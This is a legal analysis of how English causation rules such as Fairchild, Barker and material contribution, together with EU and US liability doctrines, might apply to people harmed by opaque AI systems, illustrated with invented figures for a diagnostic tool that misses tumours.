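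Retraining one of the largest language models for a single lawsuit is unaffordable, though retraining a small diagnostic model may not be. Claims about the training data of very large models therefore come closest to the impossibility of proof in Fairchild. But retraining even these models is possible in principle. A court would have to decide whether a prohibitive cost counts as a limit of science, and nothing in Lord Bingham's conditions suggests that it does.

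### A missed tumour in numbers

The following figures are invented. A diagnostic tool misses 12 tumours in every 1,000 scans, rather than 8, because a supplier carelessly provided some mislabelled training data. One patient whose tumour it missed sues the supplier for £180,000 of damage that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented.

The bad data increased the risk of a missed tumour by half and accounts for 4 of the 12 misses. The chance that it caused this patient's injury is therefore 33%, so she fails the but-for test and receives nothing. She would also fail if the court required at least a doubling of risk, which would take 16 misses. St John's Chambers' *Breach of duty and causation* (2018) suggests that a doubling may be required for indivisible injuries outside asbestos cases, but notes that the point is controversial.

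If a court applied the Fairchild exception, a 50% increase in risk would easily count as material. Under Barker, the supplier would be severally liable for a third of the damages, or £60,000, and the patient would bear the remaining £120,000. If all 12 patients had the same losses and sued, the supplier would pay £720,000, which equals the cost of the four injuries it caused.

However, this patient would rely on the most doubtful part of the English rule. There is only one careless defendant, and the other two-thirds of the risk comes from errors that even a carefully trained tool would make. The UK Supreme Court allowed a claim like this for mesothelioma in Sienkiewicz, but the Canadian Supreme Court's rule in Clements would not allow it.

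The estimate that the tool would have missed only eight tumours with correct labels must normally come from testing a version trained on them. If that version still exists, an expert can run this patient's scan through it. If it finds the tumour, the patient can probably prove her case in the ordinary way and recover the full £180,000. If it misses the tumour, the bad data probably made no difference to her. Assuming the correctly trained version misses no tumour that the faulty one found, four of the 12 patients would win in full and eight would lose.

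The evidence that proves an increased risk will therefore often make the exception unnecessary. The exception would still be useful if repeated retraining gave mixed results for her scan, or if experts could estimate the increase in risk only from similar tools. But if the developer had kept the error rates and deleted the model, the obstacle to proving causation would again be missing records.

### Are the causes of the same kind?

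Since Barker, the exception has required the possible causes to work by the same mechanism. Contributors' mistakes do not meet this requirement merely because they all reach the victim through the same AI output, though a claimant might argue that this makes the system the only agent. That argument would also bring Wilsher within the exception, but the claim there fell outside it even though all five possible causes led to the same damage to the baby's eyes. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2009), Lord Justice Waller described Wilsher as a case of "different distinct causes which operated in a different way".

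Two suppliers who provide similarly mislabelled scans resemble two employers who expose a worker to the same dust. But if the possible causes are a supplier's mislabelled data and a hospital's decision to set the tool's alarm threshold too high, the case looks more like Wilsher. The data changes what the tool has learned, while the threshold changes how suspicious a scan must look before the tool reports it. Lord Rodger's version of the condition also covers causes that work in substantially the same way, which leaves some room to argue that the exception still applies. Opacity makes this harder to argue, because the claimant has to show that the two mistakes worked in substantially the same way inside a system whose workings nobody can explain.

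The judges in Fairchild also relied on every employer's duty to protect its workers from this disease. Contributors to an AI system may have no such duty to the person harmed. The Law Commission thought that a healthcare provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but was unsure about the companies that prepare the data or develop the underlying model. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thought developers of general-purpose models were unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If they owe no duty, a claim against them would fail before the court reached causation.

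### Dividing the damages

Liability shares under Barker would be harder to calculate for AI contributors than for employers who exposed workers to asbestos. Mislabelled scans and badly chosen settings cannot be measured in a common unit, as asbestos exposure can by fibre dose.

The tool's error rate is the most promising substitute. Suppose the tool's developer also used the wrong training settings, and experts can estimate the error rate for each combination (the figures are again invented).

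| Mistakes present | Tumours missed per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 |
| Mislabelled data only | 12 |
| Wrong settings only | 10 |
| Both | 18 |

With both mistakes present, carelessness accounts for 10 of the 18 misses, or 56%. Correcting the data alone would prevent 8 of them (44%), and correcting the settings alone would prevent 6 (33%). The patient can therefore prove that the two defendants together probably caused her injury, but not that either one individually did. Her claim is much closer to the original case for Fairchild than the claim against a single supplier is, and it may also satisfy the Canadian rule.

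The two defendants together would owe 10/18 of her £180,000, or £100,000, but the figures do not determine how to divide it. The bad data adds 4 misses to a tool with correct settings and 8 to a tool with wrong ones, so the supplier's share could be anywhere from £40,000 to £80,000, with the developer paying the rest. Averaging the two results gives £60,000 for the supplier and £40,000 for the developer. A court could reasonably choose this convention, but the evidence does not require it.

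Some American proposals divide liability largely by how each party behaved. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would grade each contributor's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was, but he accepts that how to divide responsibility is still an unsolved problem when many people build one system. *Operational Agency* (2026) would have a court judge the developer by the system's characteristics at release, and the user by what they did with a system of that kind. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes the contributions of users and AI systems as exceedingly difficult, if not impossible, to disentangle. Even a workable measure of blame would not fit Barker, which divides damages by how much risk each party added, because a very careless party may have added less risk than a slightly careless one.

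If the supplier in the tumour example were insolvent, the patient would receive only the developer's £40,000. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers expects claims about AI components to face a further obstacle, because the manufacturers are often likely to be outside the UK.

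## Would another rule serve people harmed by AI better?

To recover even a share of her damages under Fairchild, the patient in the tumour example would have to prove that a supplier or developer owed her a duty of care, was careless, and materially increased the risk of a missed tumour. Several other rules would require her to prove less or allow her to recover more. These rules would also affect developers differently, particularly in whether they benefit from keeping the records that show what went wrong.

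### When every wrongdoer contributed

In its final statement, the UKJT added a discussion of material contribution to damage, the rule from Bonnington. According to Mishcon de Reya, the rule applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Courts have mostly used it for industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UKJT noted that the Supreme Court had recently endorsed it more generally. The UKJT saw "no reason in principle" against using it for AI.

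Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report a UKJT example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they take the pollution above a threshold. Whether the case needs a special rule depends on how much each plant discharges. In this table, the threshold is 100 units and the plants are the only source of pollution.

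| Discharge | Pollution without one of the plants | Is each plant a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Two plants, 60 units each | 60, below the threshold | Yes |
| Two plants, 120 units each | 120, above the threshold | No |
| Three plants, 60 units each | 120, above the threshold | No |

With two plants at 60 units each, both operators are liable under the ordinary test. With two plants at 120 units each, either plant could have done the damage alone, so each operator can argue that the other plant would have caused it anyway. Only the three smaller plants make contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient.

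An AI claim could have the same structure. A hospital's system might move a patient to the back of the queue whenever at least two of three diagnostic tools rate her as low risk. If three careless developers supply tools that all wrongly give her that rating, correcting any one tool would still leave her at the back, so none is a but-for cause of the delay. It would be absurd for each developer to escape liability because the others were careless too, and the rule on material contribution to damage prevents that.

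But the problem in Fairchild was different. Each plant's waste is known to have been in the river, and each tool's rating is known to have counted towards the delay, whereas nobody in Fairchild knew whether a particular employer's dust had done any harm. Opacity usually leaves a claimant in the same position as the claimants in Fairchild.

The 2026 case *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health* concerned Covid-19 infections in care homes, which could have come from innocent sources or allegedly wrongful ones. The claimants relied first on Fairchild and later on material contribution to the infection. According to *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, by the law firm CMS, they failed because they could not link the infections to virus particles for which a defendant was to blame. The judge feared that accepting proof of added risk as enough would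 apply Fairchild without its limits. A patient who can show only that bad data made a missed tumour more likely would face the same objection.

A claimant who proves a contribution to an indivisible injury may collect full damages. According to the law reporters ICLR, the trial judge in Holmes v Poeton (2023) had held a company liable for all the consequences of a worker's Parkinson's disease. The Court of Appeal agreed that the rule applies to indivisible diseases, and rejected its own 2010 statement that the rule covers only diseases that get worse with each dose. The company still won the appeal, because the worker had not proved that exposure to a solvent at work had contributed to his disease. In *Causation of indivisible diseases*, CMS wrote that the court's reasoning was open to challenge and expected the Supreme Court to decide the point eventually.

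### Missing records

English judges can already help a claimant whose difficulty comes from missing records. If a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, they judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), a ferry company had breached its duty to measure the noise in which its employees worked. Mr Keefe lost his claim for hearing damage at trial, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, as Insurance Post's *Law report* notes.

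Mandagere gives two of the UKJT's examples of how this could work for AI. An application developer might have failed to make sure certain inputs were recorded, or a professional might have failed to write down why they relied on an output.

Resolving doubt against a party that deleted relevant records could decide a close case. Suppose the developer of the diagnostic tool carelessly mislabelled the training data and then, in breach of duty, deleted the records needed to compare the tool with a correctly trained version. The tool misses 12 tumours in every 1,000 scans. The patient's expert thinks a correctly trained tool would have missed 5, and the developer's expert thinks 8. On her expert's figure, the bad data accounts for 7 of the 12 misses, or 58%, and she wins the full £180,000. On the developer's figure, it accounts for 4 of the 12, or 33%, and she loses. A judge who resolves the doubt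 against the developer will probably find for her without relying on Fairchild.

The approach works only against a defendant who had a duty to keep the records, so it could not be used against a data supplier when a developer deleted them. The claimant also needs some evidence for the judge to view generously. If both experts agreed that the probability of causation was 33%, a generous view of the evidence could not raise it to 51%.

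A developer with no duty to keep records may be better off without them, so the benefit depends on courts or legislators saying which records developers must keep. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. But the EU has postponed many of the obligations for these systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone ones and August 2028 for some built into other products, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Until an English court or regulator sets a standard, a claimant would probably need industry guidance and experts to show that a careful developer would have kept the missing log.

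### Accidents that suggest carelessness

Fairchild cannot help a claimant who is unable to prove that anybody was careless, but an older principle sometimes can. Under res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a judge may infer negligence from the accident itself. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen if people take proper care, the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it, and there must be no other adequate explanation. The classic English case is Scott v London and St Katherine Docks (1865), in which sacks of sugar fell on a man at a dock.

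Modern judges often avoid the Latin but reason in much the same way. In Thomas v Curley (2013), a patient's bile duct was injured during supposedly uncomplicated gallbladder surgery, at a point some distance from where the surgeon was operating. The Court of Appeal agreed that the injury called for an explanation. A similar inference would be natural if an AI tool reported a scan as clear when any radiologist could see a large tumour on it.

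Most AI errors are less obvious. In the tumour example, two-thirds of the misses would have happened without any carelessness, so a missed tumour is weak evidence of negligence. The patient cannot satisfy the principle's first condition merely by showing that the tool was wrong.

Control is also hard to establish when a hospital can switch a tool off but only the developer can inspect or change the model. Each may say the other had control. The patient could often avoid this dispute by suing the hospital under its non-delegable duty, which can make it liable even if it took all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman.

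A defendant can also rebut the inference of negligence by proving that it took reasonable care, even if it cannot explain the accident. A health authority did this in Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay (1998), after a spinal anaesthetic left a man with unexplained nerve damage. Developers therefore have good reason to test their systems properly and keep the results, so claimants relying on res ipsa loquitur will seldom defeat a well-documented defence. Claimants' lawyers also cannot easily predict when a judge will draw the inference.

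### The EU's presumptions

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. The Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume some of these in certain circumstances. It presumes a defect if any of the following is true:

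- The defendant has failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to do so.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A missed tumour is typical of a tool that has learned to treat tumours as healthy tissue, so the patient would have a good chance of benefiting from this presumption.

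A further presumption, aimed at complex products, applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. She then has to show only that the defect or the link is "likely". Under the Directive's introductory text, she need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove.

The Directive does not define "likely". If it means more than 50%, the presumption would add almost nothing to the English standard of proof, though it would still help in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. If it means something lower, national courts will have to decide how much lower, and a patient with a 33% chance cannot be confident of winning.

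The defendant can rebut any of the presumptions. The manufacturer of the diagnostic tool could run the patient's scan through a correctly trained version, or argue from the error rates that the tool would probably have missed her tumour anyway. If the rebuttal fails, the manufacturer owes her full damages, jointly and severally with any other liable company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Fairchild gives English claimants no such help with manufacturers based abroad.

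English law offers much less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault. However, Clyde & Co reports the UKJT's view that the Act probably covers an AI-enabled fridge but not AI supplied only as software. The Law Commission is reviewing how the regime should apply to AI and other software, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). If Parliament extended the Act to software and added presumptions like those in Article 10, many injured claimants would have little reason to argue about Fairchild.

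The Directive also has gaps. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and lost data. Clyde & Co describes a retailer that loses millions because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. The retailer could not claim that loss under the Directive and would depend mainly on its contracts with suppliers. The Directive usually doesn't make a hospital liable for carelessly choosing the wrong settings for a tool either, because the hospital is not the manufacturer.

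In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with careless users and developers. It would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the damage. Of all the European proposals, this came closest to addressing the problem of tracing an opaque output back to somebody's mistake. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

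### Two American ideas

American product liability law has a malfunction doctrine, which resembles both res ipsa loquitur and Article 10. If the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the dealer, the buyer does not have to identify the broken part. A court can infer a defect because such accidents usually result from one, as long as the accident was not due solely to other causes. In 2026, Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed a malfunction doctrine for AI within negligence law.

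If a court inferred carelessness from a malfunction, a claimant would not have to find the particular mistake in the model's development. This inference would work best for systems with a clear task, such as a delivery robot that drives into a wall. It is harder to say when a chatbot has malfunctioned, because even a well-made chatbot sometimes gives false answers. If several companies had built a system and any one of them might have made the mistake, the claimant would still face the Fairchild problem of proving which one caused the harm.

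Market share liability, which American courts used in the DES litigation, addresses that problem of identification. Lior, another legal scholar, proposed it for AI in 2024.

Market share liability suits products that are equally dangerous, as the DES pills were, but AI systems differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose company X has 60% of a market and its system causes one injury per 1,000 uses, while company Y has 40% and its system causes nine. For every 1,000 uses across the market, X causes 0.6 injuries and Y causes 3.6, so X is responsible for about 14% of the injuries. Under market share liability, X would pay 60% of the damages, and Y would get 40% of the savings from X's safer design. A court could correct for this by measuring the risk of each system, but that would be very close to applying Barker.

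People harmed by AI also usually know which product they used. They struggle to find out who made the mistake inside it, and the possible culprits, such as a data supplier and a model developer, do not compete in the same market. The rule might fit a fraud victim who was deceived by a cloned voice and cannot tell which company's software produced it. Even then, she would have to show that the companies were at fault for making the fraud possible, and Freshfields reports the UKJT's view that developers will generally not be liable for criminal misuse of their systems.

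### Would easier proof make AI safer?

Developers may object that it is unfair to make them pay when nobody can explain how a system works. Abungu argued in 2026 that this opacity results from developers' own choices. The argument is most convincing for records, because a developer can choose to keep old versions of a model, its test results and its logs.

The argument is weaker for the design of the model. A developer could choose a simpler model that experts can interpret, but it may be less accurate. If an interpretable tool missed 15 tumours in every 1,000 scans and an opaque one missed 8, patients would be worse off with the interpretable tool, even though it would make their claims easier to prove. A rule that penalised every kind of opacity could therefore cause more injuries than it compensated.

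The tumour example shows how each rule would affect a company's decision to keep records. Bad data causes 4 of the 12 missed tumours, and all 12 patients sue for £180,000 each. The table gives the company's total bill if an expert can still run each scan through a correctly trained version, and if not.

| Rule | Experts cannot run the scans again | Experts can run the scans again |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | £0 | £720,000 |
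| Fairchild exception with Barker shares | £720,000 | £720,000 |
| Presumption that the defect caused the harm | £2,160,000 | £720,000 |

Under the but-for test, the company saves £720,000 if the means of testing disappear, unless the court holds the loss of the evidence against it. Under Fairchild, it pays the same either way, provided that the patients can prove the error rates. Under a presumption, it saves £1,440,000 by keeping the means of testing, because it can show that eight of the tumours would have gone unnoticed anyway. A presumption therefore gives it the strongest incentive to keep good records. The first figure in the bottom row applies only if the court does not accept general error rates as a sufficient rebuttal.

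But a company that cannot run the test, perhaps because retraining a very large model would cost too much, pays for three times the harm it caused. It might therefore withdraw a useful product. If radiologists working alone would miss 20 tumours in every 1,000 scans and the faulty tool misses 12, withdrawing the tool would leave 8 more tumours undetected for every 1,000 scans.

The usual reply is that careful developers have nothing to fear, because a claimant must still prove a breach of duty. That is true under Fairchild, material contribution to damage and claimant benevolence, so a developer that tested its system properly should win under any of them, even if the system then injures someone. It would still have to pay lawyers and experts to establish that it was careful.

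The reply is less persuasive for res ipsa loquitur and a malfunction doctrine, under which the court infers the breach from the accident and a careful developer needs records to rebut the inference. It does not apply to the EU Directive, which makes even a careful manufacturer liable for a defective product unless it has a specific defence. One such defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict it.

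Rules about duty can also discourage care. The UKJT suggested that an application developer who issues updates to reduce risks may be more likely to owe a duty of care. This surprised the law firm A&O Shearman because it could penalise developers for making their products safer, though the firm thought other pressures would probably outweigh this disincentive. A developer that leaves a known fault in place makes an injury more likely, and if a court finds that it owed a duty even without issuing updates, its failure to fix the fault may be the breach.
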